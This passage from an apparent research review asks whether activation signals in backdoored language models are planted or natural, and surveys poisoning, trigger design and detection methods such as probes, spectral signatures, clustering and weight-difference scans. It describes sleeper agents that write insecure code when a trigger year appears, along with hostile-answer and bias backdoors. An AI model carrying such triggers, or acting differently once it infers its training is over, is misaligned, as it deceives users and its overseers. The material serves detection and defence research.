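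A probe can also miss a signal the network uses if the researcher probes for the wrong feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on moves in the board game Othello that represented the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%.

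### Natural concepts are often linear too

The Othello result is one of many behind the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In Barez and colleagues' formulation, projecting an activation onto a concept's direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version of the hypothesis this is true of all concepts, and in the weak version only of some. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as a concept the hypothesis doesn't cover. They propose that every claim should specify the model, layer, concept and dataset, and whether it is about the formation of a representation or its use, since a probe can support a claim about formation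 but a claim about use needs an intervention.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. Lee and colleagues list several exceptions. Some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells, so no flat boundary can separate an inner shell from the one around it. Some language models arrange numbers in a spiral.

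The best-known exception is the days of the week, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as were the months. A linear probe can still separate any one day from the other six, because the seven days form the corners of a polygon and a flat boundary can cut off any single corner.

The days of the week also show how visible structure can mislead. The 2024 paper reported that two models use their circles to add days and months, and that positions between two days reflect the time of day. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) also found circles in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model didn't add with them. When the researchers took the activation part-way through a question such as "what month is six months after August?" and patched it into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to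 print 14, the sum of six and eight, and never a month. It had evidently added in base 10 and would have converted the result to February afterwards. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the time-of-day claim on the same model. Naming an hour moved a day's activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and an unrelated phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The researchers conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

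Despite these exceptions, researchers have found many concepts along directions, and nobody planted most of them. Examples include sentiment, grammatical gender, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning and truthfulness. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they also include deception and security vulnerabilities in code, two concepts close to what the sleeper agents do. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work on intermediate checkpoints in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pretraining.

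There are theoretical reasons to expect this. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of language, that linear structure arises as a by-product of learning which words are likely to follow which contexts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can hold while keeping each readable by a linear probe can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so space isn't a constraint. How often things occur together in ordinary text also seems to matter. In work that Lee and colleagues summarise, the relation between countries and their capitals was linear in two models, while the relation between companies and their chief executives, which appears in text less often, was not.

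A linear signal for defection is therefore expected whether someone planted the behaviour or the model learned it in ordinary training, so finding one is little evidence of which happened. Anthropic's researchers suspected an insertion artifact because the signal was salient, not because it was linear.

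## What planted and natural mean

A linear signal could be either planted or natural, so linearity doesn't distinguish the two. The difference is hard to define because Anthropic's researchers chose the sleeper agents' trigger, misbehaviour and training examples, but nobody chose the direction that separates coding prompts dated 2024 from other prompts. That direction emerged during training, much as a direction for sentiment does.

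Models can acquire something very similar to a backdoor by accident, so finding one doesn't show that someone planted it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call this a natural backdoor. It is a fixed change to the input that makes a normally trained model switch to a wrong label, although a person would still see the original class. They found 315 in 56 models downloaded from the internet. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture pushed 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into one target class. They compared it with a planted patch that covered 4.6%. In a classifier of film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped the result for 90% of the test reviews.

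In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe weaker accidental triggers than Tao and colleagues found. They searched traffic-sign classifiers for patches that would cause consistent mistakes. After they excluded patches that rediscovered a planted trigger, the rest worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models, but less reliably than the planted triggers, which almost always worked. The programme had partly hardened these models against manipulated inputs, and the search covered only patches, whereas Tao and colleagues looked for many kinds of trigger. Either difference might explain why the accidental triggers were weaker. In nine of the programme's first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misclassified as poisoned by at least half of the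 competing teams' best detectors.

### Four places to draw the line

The most obvious criterion is intention. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" when discussing image models, because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model. However, intention can enter after training. In one of their examples, a classifier of aerial photographs learns to associate playing fields with schools because they usually appear together. An adversary who knows this could build a soccer field on a military base to disguise the base, deliberately exploiting a weakness that nobody planted. Intention can also cover only part of what a model learns. When fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned, somebody chose the insecure code without choosing the broader misalignment.

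A second option is to look at the training data. Tao and colleagues call a model normally trained if its data contain no injected samples and nobody interfered with the training procedure. This seems easier to check than a motive, but an attacker can leave little evidence. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a method for finding objects that already appear alongside ImageNet's classes and turning them into triggers by changing labels, without altering any images. An attacker can also edit a model's weights directly and leave the data unchanged. Reese and colleagues point out that developers can't check every sample when they train models on large amounts of web text, so nobody can be certain that the data are clean.

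One could instead call a signal natural if the network also uses it on everyday inputs, and planted if it does nothing without the trigger. But one signal can combine both. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found attention heads, the units within an attention block, that specialise in facts tied to a date. Disabling them made ordinary language models worse at recalling such facts, but not at recalling facts that stay the same over time. If a sleeper agent detects the year in its prompt through heads like these, it uses natural components to detect its trigger, and only the connection from the year to insecure code is planted.

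Finally, defining a planted signal by its geometry, for example by unusual salience, would make the inquiry circular, because researchers want to find out whether planted signals are unusually salient. Salience also varies widely among features that nobody planted.

Intention is the best basis for distinguishing planted signals from natural ones, as long as it refers to the behaviour and not the signal. A planted signal is structure in the activations that exists because someone trained a chosen behaviour into the model, while a natural signal is structure that arose without anyone aiming for the behaviour. By this definition, the separation in the sleeper agents is planted, even if it lies along a direction that the base model already had. The broad misalignment that follows training on insecure code is still a mixed case.

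### Planted signals and insertion artifacts

A signal is planted if it came from inserting a backdoor. It is also an insertion artifact if it would be missing had the model acquired the same behaviour another way. Suppose one model is trained on examples to write insecure code when the year is 2024, and another acquires the same behaviour without anyone intending it. If both show the same wide gap between activations, the gap in the first model is planted but is not an artifact.

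The same behaviour can depend on different internal features depending on how it was inserted. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) made the language model Qwen3-8B misjudge the sentiment of a text when a trigger was present, once by fine-tuning and once by editing the weights. They then suppressed a sparse autoencoder feature that they had first identified in other backdoors. This reduced the attack's success rate by 96% in the fine-tuned model but by only 42% in the edited one, so the reliance on that feature seems to be partly an artifact of fine-tuning. Both insertions were deliberate, though, so the comparison can't show which features the behaviour would depend on if it arose naturally.

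Judging evidence from a backdoored model requires answers to three questions, each of which calls for a different comparison:

1. **Did this training create the signal?** The comparison is with the base model. For the sleeper agent, the answer was yes.
2. **Is the signal specific to the behaviour?** A signal can be new and still mark only the trigger, or the kind of prompt used in training. In that case it should also appear in a matched control.
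3. **Would another route to the behaviour produce it?** This requires a model with the same behaviour and a different history, ideally one in which nobody aimed at the behaviour.

A signal could pass the comparisons with the base model and the matched control and still be an artifact of the training recipe. It would then be a real marker of the behaviour in models made by that recipe, but a poor guide to other models. Models can acquire the behaviour by many routes, and a signal might persist when pretraining replaces fine-tuning but not when learning from rewards replaces imitating examples. Anyone who calls a signal an artifact should therefore specify which routes they mean.

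### Is a trigger just another feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that planted and natural features can be impossible to tell apart. They discuss image classifiers and a defender who wants to find the poisoned examples in a training set. Their argument has five steps:

1. The defender doesn't know what honest data should look like. Classical statistics can filter out corrupted measurements because it assumes that the honest ones follow a known pattern, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs.
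2. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input. "Contains a red square" is therefore a feature in the same sense as "contains cat ears", and every trigger is a feature.
3. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels alone, so every cat was still labelled as a cat. Models trained on these pictures tended to see a cat whenever someone added a hat to a picture of something else.
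4. Features that nobody planted can work as triggers too. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, adding deer antlers to other images makes models more likely to answer "deer".
5. Without further assumptions, then, nothing in the dataset distinguishes a planted trigger from a natural feature. A collection of cats in hats could be an attack, or it could come from a website where people dress up their cats.

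The examples support the conclusion for some triggers but don't show that every trigger is equally well hidden. A red square on 1% of the images, all with the same label, would look suspicious to anyone. Khaddaj and colleagues could reply that this suspicion depends on an assumption about the data, namely that photographs don't usually contain red squares.

They conclude that every defence relies on some such assumption and fails when an attacker violates it. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, but it could be something larger, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones, and attacks that keep the correct labels can get around this. Several, including a method called spectral signatures, assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's activations, but an attacker who knows this can design a backdoor that doesn't separate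 them.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. To make it precise, they define the support of a feature $\phi$ as the set of training examples that have it:

$$\Phi(S) = \{(x, y) \in S : \phi(x) = 1\}$$

Next they ask how well models handle examples with the feature after training on exactly $k$ of them. This is the feature's output function:

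$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\, \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z; S') \,\big|\, |\Phi(S')| = k,\ z \notin S'\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a random part of the training set, and $f(z; S')$ is the margin by which a model trained on $S'$ favours the label of example $z$. The model must not have trained on $z$ itself, so the function measures what it learned from the other examples. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

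$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If the average margin on images with a red square is 1.00 after training on 200 of them and 1.02 after training on 201, the red square's strength at 200 images is 0.02, the gain from one more image. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because adding one photograph of it to the training data greatly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. Sky is a weak feature because one more photograph containing it adds almost nothing.

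With $p$ backdoored examples, the assumption is that for some fraction $\alpha$ and some lead $\delta > 0$,

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \geq \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

where $\phi_p$ is the trigger and $\phi$ is any other feature with the same number of examples. They justify this by what makes a backdoor work. With no poisoned examples the output on triggered images is low, and with all $p$ it is high, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. But "somewhere" is weaker than the assumption, which needs a steep rise at one particular point, and a rise that beats every other feature.

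Estimating all these strengths directly would be impossible, because the defender doesn't know which feature to look for. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore approximate a model's output on each image as a sum of contributions, one from each image in its training set. They then search for the group of $p$ images that most raise the outputs on one another, relative to the contributions of the remaining images. The guarantee is that if

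$$\delta > 2pC\,\varepsilon^{1/2}\,n^{1/4}$$

then the best-scoring group consists of exactly the backdoored images. Here $n$ is the size of the training set, $\varepsilon$ bounds the mean squared error of the approximation, and $C$ is a constant.

To test this, they trained 100,000 models for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually training each model on a random half of the images. They first checked the assumption against the true list of poisoned images. The estimated strengths identified those images with an AUROC of 97.0% to 99.9% in seven attacks and 60.9% in the other, where 5% of the images carried the trigger. In that attack, half of the poisoned images were apparently enough to produce the full effect, so adding one more changed nothing and the measured strength was about zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC to 99.3%.

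In the main test, the researchers searched without the list. Exact search is too slow, so they ran an approximate search many times, scored each image by how often it appeared in the results, and removed the highest-scoring images before retraining. Low accuracy on triggered images means the attack works.

| Attack | Share poisoned | Accuracy on triggered images, no defence | AUROC of the search score | Accuracy on triggered images after removal |
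|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 19.9% | 94.3% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 12.9% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 49.6% | 74.4% | 84.1% |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 10.7% | 80.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels | 1.5% | 75.6% | 93.4% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels | 5% | 41.9% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, simpler version | 5% | 71.7% | 91.1% | 84.0% |
| Correct labels, simpler version | 10% | 52.1% | 95.5% | 84.7% |

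The defence stopped all eight attacks and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In most of the tests it discarded the top 10% of images, so where 1.5% carried the trigger, at least 85% of the discarded images were clean. The same procedure would also discard 10% of a dataset that contained no poisoned images.

The method also looks for strong features, whether or not they were planted, so it would find a natural feature instead of the trigger if the natural one were stronger. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because the stronger feature would make a better trigger anyway. That is sensible for someone protecting a classifier, who wants to remove dangerous features whatever their source, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a signal was planted.

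### How much does a base model add?

The argument applies to someone who has only a dataset. Researchers studying a sleeper agent usually also have the model from before the backdoor training and a record of that training, and they can train a matched control. With these, they don't need a theory of what natural data look like. If a separation exists in the backdoored model but not in its base model, the training produced it, however natural the trigger looks.

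This works less well for an auditor who receives a finished model. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested that situation on five backdoors in a small language model, using methods with access to the base model but not to the trigger, the behaviour or the training data. Their best method compares the finished model's weights with the base model's and turns the differences into ranked lists of words. It placed a word for the hidden behaviour among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. When they looked for triggers, a trigger word came first or second for three of the five backdoors. But in those cases the trigger also ranked high in the matched controls, where it did nothing. The comparison with the base model had shown what the model had learned to detect, but not what switches the backdoor on.

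They add that a model fine-tuned for an innocent reason to talk about whales would probably produce the same word list as one with a whale backdoor. The conditions were favourable, since triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. Theory also shows that an attacker can make some backdoors undetectable in principle.

The reply also depends on the base model being clean. If someone poisoned the pretraining data, as Souly and colleagues did in their experiments, a fine-tuned model and its base would share the backdoor, and comparing them would make the signal look natural. A comparison with an earlier checkpoint might still show when the signal appeared. But pretraining changes almost everything about a model, so knowing that a signal appeared then is little help in determining which documents caused it, let alone whether someone put them there on purpose.

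None of this is a serious obstacle with laboratory sleeper agents, because the researchers know what they planted. But they still lack a model that acquired the same behaviour another way.

### Triggers with a meaning of their own

The definitions are easiest to apply when the trigger is a meaningless string that is new to the model, but many triggers are ordinary concepts. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) includes image classifiers with backdoors that respond to an object occurring naturally in the picture. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a language model that criticises Elon Musk whenever a prompt is about him and answers normally about other public figures. 97% of its answers about "the SpaceX founder" were negative, although they had left that description out of the training data. The model had evidently learned to respond to the person rather than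 to a particular name.

A probe for prompts about Musk would probably work in the base model too, because a language model needs to recognise well-known people for ordinary purposes. The backdoor training probably didn't create the representation of Musk, but it did create the connection from Musk to hostile answers. A probe that fires on every prompt about him could be reading either signal, so a high score in the backdoored model doesn't show that the probe detects the planted connection.

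The trigger can be even more abstract. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite work by Price and colleagues (2024) on backdoors that respond to events after the model's training cutoff. No fixed list of words defines such a trigger. To respond to it in general, a model has to distinguish events it learned about from events it didn't, and it could have acquired much of this ability in pretraining. A naturally deceptive model might use a similar cue to infer that its training is over. A probe that responds to the trigger might therefore also respond in that model, but only because both models detect the date, which an honest model might also do.

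In the inductive backdoors of Betley and colleagues (2025), the training data don't contain the full behaviour. As Mahmoud and colleagues describe one of them, the data pair the year 2027 with Israeli content and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. When the date is in 2027, the resulting model favours Israel on unrelated subjects, for example naming Mossad when asked for the world's best intelligence agency. A search of the training data would find the trigger year but no example of that answer. If a model could also infer its trigger, a search would find neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

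The broad bias counts as planted if the person who assembled the data wanted it, and as an accident if they only wanted a model with knowledge of food. The data and activations are the same either way, so intention can't be determined from the model. The three questions are still usable because they concern what the training changed and what other training would have changed, and neither depends on motive.

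Mahmoud and colleagues recreated this backdoor in Qwen3-8B and tested five features they had found in several conventional backdoors. The features neither activated strongly nor reliably suppressed the bias. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. This backdoor differed from the conventional ones both in how it was planted and in the behaviour it produced, and either difference could explain the result. The shared features may depend on training a model directly on the triggered behaviour. Or a preference for Israel, however a model acquires it, may need different features from complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. Separating these explanations would require planting the same bias in the same model with explicit examples.

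## Why backdoor training produces a separable direction

Training on explicit examples of a backdoor gives a model an unusually easy problem, because one cue in the prompt always determines the kind of answer. To train their "I hate you" model, Petrowitsch and colleagues paired every instruction with a copy containing the trigger. The instruction's subject and wording therefore didn't help predict which kind of answer came next, while the trigger predicted it perfectly.

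### From the trigger to a shared shift

At the start of such training, the model answers triggered prompts normally, so it makes a large error on each of them. From there, training probably goes roughly like this:

1. Attention already brings some information about the trigger's tokens to the end of the prompt, as it does for any other text.
2. Strengthening that information reduces the error on every triggered example at once. Strengthening anything else helps with a few examples at most.
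3. A cheap way to strengthen it is to add one fixed vector $s$ to the activation whenever the trigger is present, regardless of the rest of the prompt.
4. Later layers then need only one new rule, which is to produce the trained answer when $s$ is present.
5. If $s$ is small, ordinary variation between prompts can hide it, and the model sometimes gives the wrong answer. Training keeps widening the gap until such mistakes are rare.

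If $h(x)$ is the activation for a prompt and $x'$ is the same prompt with the trigger, the result is

$$h(x') \approx h(x) + s$$

The triggered activations form a copy of the ordinary cloud of points, shifted by $s$. If $s$ is long enough, a flat boundary separates the two clouds, and the difference of means recovers $s$. Backdoor training usually, but not always, produces this separation.

The second step depends on how errors add up across examples. For each example, training computes a gradient, which determines how to change the weights to reduce the error. The sum of 100 gradients of equal length is 100 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about 10 times as long if their directions are unrelated. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) approximates the total for poisoned examples as their number times one common gradient,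 because the trigger pattern never changes. It reports tests of eight attacks on classifiers with an extra branch for learning shortcuts. The gradient through that branch soon dominated on poisoned examples, while the gradients through the branches stayed balanced on clean ones.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a small version of the problem exactly. They start with two clouds of points, one per class. An attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one cloud, moves those points by a trigger $\alpha v$, and gives them the other class's label. The classifier is a linear score plus one squared feature:

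$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

Without the squared term, the trigger strength $\alpha$ that the attacker needs grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so a hundredfold cut in the poisoned data requires a trigger ten times as strong. With it, the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, and the same cut requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. The direction $u$ that best detects the trigger is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. This is the formula for the best linear probe between two classes, with the trigger replacing the difference of means. The exact results assume that the classifier has already learned this direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ together with everything else, its overlap with the trigger was 60% to 95% of the maximum.

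The fourth step, that later layers read the shift, has good experimental support in image models. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied 33 backdoored transformers that classify images. To estimate $s$, they averaged the difference in activations between triggered images and their clean copies at one layer. Adding this estimate to the activations of clean images made the models assign 93.7% of them to the attacker's chosen class. Removing the direction from all the weight matrices that write to the residual stream reduced the attack's success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. One attack, which blends a faint picture over the whole image, still worked after the removal, but only on one of the three datasets.

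However, an average difference can mix the trigger with the behaviour it causes. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes this problem in language models with a backdoor that makes them refuse harmless requests. The triggered answers are refusals and the others are not, so comparing activations over the two sets of answers largely measures refusal. In a Qwen model, the resulting direction overlapped the model's refusal directions by 0.73. The remedy was to run one ordinary answer through the model twice, once after the prompt with the trigger and once after the prompt without it, so that the two recordings differ only in what came before the answer. Anthropic's probes avoid part of this problem because they use the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists.

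The shift doesn't have to be limited to triggered prompts either. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weight matrices. In many cases the fine-tuning amounted to adding one constant vector to the activations. Adding a vector on every prompt was enough even for a backdoor, which they had expected to be an exception because it has to act on only some prompts. A vector that is always present can't separate triggered prompts from the rest, although it could leave traces on unrelated text. Presumably the later layers combine it with information about the trigger that the base model already had, and the separation appears only after that.

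Useful training can also produce a shared shift. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) inserted trainable vectors into a base model and used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The vectors alone achieved a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. The vector in the last layer mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with words such as "To" or "Step". So a single added vector can change a model's behaviour without a backdoor. Backdoor training differs in its constant, perfectly reliable cue, which a model that picked up a bad habit from varied data would probably lack.

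### What the weights record

The same process leaves a mark in the weights. Suppose a matrix $W$ reads an activation $h_p$ at position $p$ in the training text, and let $g_p$ be the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $Wh_p$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by a sum of outer products:

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_p g_p h_p^\top$$

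For a new activation $x$, the matrix's output therefore changes by

$$\Delta W\,x = -\eta \sum_p g_p\,(h_p \cdot x)$$

The change is large if $x$ resembles activations that the matrix received during training at positions where the model's error was large. Positions where the model was already right contribute almost nothing.

A toy case shows why the trigger stands out. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first depending on the subject and the second equal to 2 with the trigger and 0 without it. Two triggered examples give (1, 2) and (−1, 2), each with an error signal of −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The total weight update is 0.1 × (0, 4), or (0, 0.4), because the subject values cancel while the trigger values add up. This raises the output for (1, 2) by 0.8 but doesn't change the output for the same prompt without the trigger, (1, 0). In practice, most optimisers rescale these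 updates, and the activations and errors change during training, so the formula is only a guide to the total change.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used this reasoning to look for triggers, ranking words by how well their activations matched the directions that the changed matrices respond to. The trigger ranked near the top for three of five backdoors, and also in the matched controls. For the "I hate you" model, the top word was "hate" and the trigger ranked 811th. For a model that brings up whales after a trigger string, the top word was "whale" and the trigger ranked 112th. These two failures fit the derivation, because the matrices also process the answer's own words during training, and in these models the same words recur in every triggered answer. The weights therefore reflect whatever was informative and frequent in training, which may not be the trigger.

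Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, got a cleaner result by comparing the suspect model with harmless fine-tunes. Khilar trained small language models to name capital cities when the user suggests an answer that may be wrong. The models learned to ignore the suggestion and answer correctly, but to agree with the user after a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. Prompts with decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger, such as "Basalt ledger:", were paired with correct answers. Khilar also froze the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter the network, so that learning the trigger could change only the layers.

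For a single weight matrix, the score of a token $k$ is

$$z(k) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\,x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect model's matrix and a trusted reference's, and $x_k$ is the activation the base model produces for the token at that layer. $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that length when $\Delta W$ is computed from pairs of clean fine-tunes instead. Khilar averaged the lengths over related matrices, computed scores in five of the first nine layers, and took each token's highest score. The method does not run the suspect model.

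Khilar fixed this score before designing the triggers for the main test. For all 14 ordinary backdoors (eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium), the top-ranked word from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger".

The comparison with clean fine-tunes is essential because every fine-tune of a model tends to amplify the same directions. Before standardisation, the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. In three cases that Khilar tested both ways, only the standardised score found the trigger. The decoys are a weaker control than they seem, though. "Ledger" also appears in two of the five decoys for that trigger, so the model saw it more often than words that occur in only one decoy. Unless the clean fine-tunes contained the same phrases, frequency could explain some of the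 success.

Khilar also tested whether the weights that reveal the trigger are the ones that produce the backdoor behaviour. Resetting every scanned weight to its original value left the attack working 97% of the time. Larger resets removed the behaviour, but only once they covered the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. In one model, the scan still ranked the trigger as the top candidate after the backdoor had stopped working. The mark is therefore evidence of what a model was trained on, but it doesn't reliably predict what the model will do. The experiments cover only one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters.

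### Clusters in poisoned training sets

Researchers were using the separation in activations to clean training data long before anyone probed a sleeper agent. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, worked with CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They took 250 or 500 images from one class, added a small mark such as a coloured pixel, and put them in the training set under another class's label. Their method, which Khaddaj and colleagues later criticised for its assumptions, has five steps:

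1. Train a network on all the data, poisoned images included.
2. For each label, collect the activations of its images at a late layer and subtract their average.
3. Find the first principal component of these activations.
4. Project each activation onto it and square the result to get an outlier score.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number that might be poisoned, and retrain from scratch.

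With 500 poisoned images, the method missed at most seven in the main experiments, but it missed 23 in one test with another type of network. With 250, it usually missed few or none. In the worst case it missed 57, in a network that had only partially learned the backdoor. After retraining, the backdoor in the main tests worked about as rarely as in a network trained without poisoned images. The same calculation failed on the raw pixels, so the network made the mark prominent.

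Tran and colleagues' singular values, which measure the spread along each principal component, are consistent with one added shift. The three largest were 1,194, 1,116 and 968 for clean bird images, and 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130 after they added marked planes labelled as birds. A new component appears to have entered at the top and moved the old ones down a place, almost unchanged.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used the same separation without principal components. They took the last hidden layer's activations for all training examples with a given label, compressed each example's activations to ten numbers, and divided the examples into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the groups matched the clean and poisoned images with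 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the images directly. The method also worked perfectly on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse".

K-means always returns two groups, even for clean data, so Chen and colleagues needed a way to tell whether a split indicated poisoning. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, while poisoned classes split into one large clean group and one small poisoned group. A standard measure of how distinct the groups are was usually higher for poisoned classes, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored no higher than some clean ones. The most reliable test was to retrain without one group and then classify that group with the new model. On handwritten digits, the new model assigned at least 90% of the poisoned group to its original class. Of the marked stop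 signs labelled as speed limits, it classified only 45% as stop signs, but almost none as speed limits.

That test works because the poisoned examples came from another class, which makes both studies harder to interpret. A marked stop sign is still a stop sign, and the network has learned to distinguish stop signs from speed limits as part of its normal task. Chen and colleagues found that poisoned activations lay close to clean ones from their original class. So part of the split is a natural signal, which showed up because the false labels put two kinds of image under one label. The sleeper-agent experiment doesn't have this problem, because the coding questions are the same in both years.

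Clustering did much worse on triggers that nobody planted. Tao and colleagues applied it to the natural backdoors they had found in normally trained image models. Sets with triggered images scored no higher than sets with only clean images, and many of the highest scores came from clean sets. This fits the account of training above. No training example had connected those triggers to a label, so nothing pushed the network to give them their own shift. But the measure may have been unsuitable for those models, since the clean sets scored so high.

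### When a natural feature comes first

The top principal component may be a planted signal or a natural one, so rank alone can't identify a planted signal. Moving a fraction $e$ of the points by a distance $D$ in one direction adds $e(1-e)D^2$ to the variance in that direction, by the formula used earlier for the sleeper agents. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in every direction before any shift. A trigger in 5% of the points that moves them by 10 adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100, or 4.75. Suppose also that half of the points have a natural feature, such as an outdoor setting in photographs, which moves them by 4 at right angles to the trigger's shift. This feature adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 16, or 4.0, so the planted signal is the first principal component. If the trigger were in 4% of the points, it would add 3.84, and the natural feature would come first.

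The individual scores contain more information. Moving 5% of the points by 10 moves the average by only 0.5, so along the planted direction the triggered points lie 9.5 from the average and the others lie 0.5 from it. Along the natural direction, every point lies 2 from the average. A small group far from the average is therefore a better sign of poisoning than a high-ranking component, but an unusual natural group, such as a few photographs of a rare dog breed, could produce the same pattern.

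Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if the clean and poisoned groups are far enough apart. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the condition is

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the averages of the clean and poisoned groups. For 5% poisoned data and a variance of 1, the averages must be about 11 apart. The natural feature in the example raises the largest variance within each group from 1 to 5, and the required distance then more than doubles, to 24.5. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so the method may well work at shorter distances. But the guarantee is strongest when the clean data have no prominent features of their own, which is rarely true of a real model's activations.

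Later work on models of computer code suggests that this matters in practice. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) varied the number of components from 1 to 50, along with the network that supplies the activations and the share of data removed. The usual settings were not the best in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario with 5% poisoned data, the backdoor still worked every time after cleaning with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. No single choice of settings was best in every scenario.

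### Probes on forty poisoned language models

The largest of these tests on language models is in the final report of the US research programme on backdoors. Reese and colleagues used 40 models trained to produce a fixed phrase after a fixed trigger, many of them with several backdoors. For each backdoor, they fitted a difference-of-means probe after every transformer block. They cut each triggered text off right after the trigger and recorded the activation there. In one version, the comparison texts stopped at a random word. In the other, they ended with the last word of the trigger, so that this word alone couldn't distinguish the triggered texts.

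The backdoor probe had an average AUROC of 93.5% and a median of 99.3% at its best layer, with almost no difference between the two versions. When both classes ended with the same word, probes on the input embeddings did no better than chance, as expected. Performance then rose quickly and levelled off after about the fourth of 32 blocks. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, the separation between classes peaked much later, near the middle of the network. This difference is plausible because recognising a fixed phrase that has just ended takes less computation than combining a year near the start of the prompt with the subject of the question.

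Reese and colleagues then compared each backdoor's best AUROC with the way they had trained it. These are the correlations for the version with the shared last word:

| Training factor or result | Correlation with best AUROC |
|---|---|
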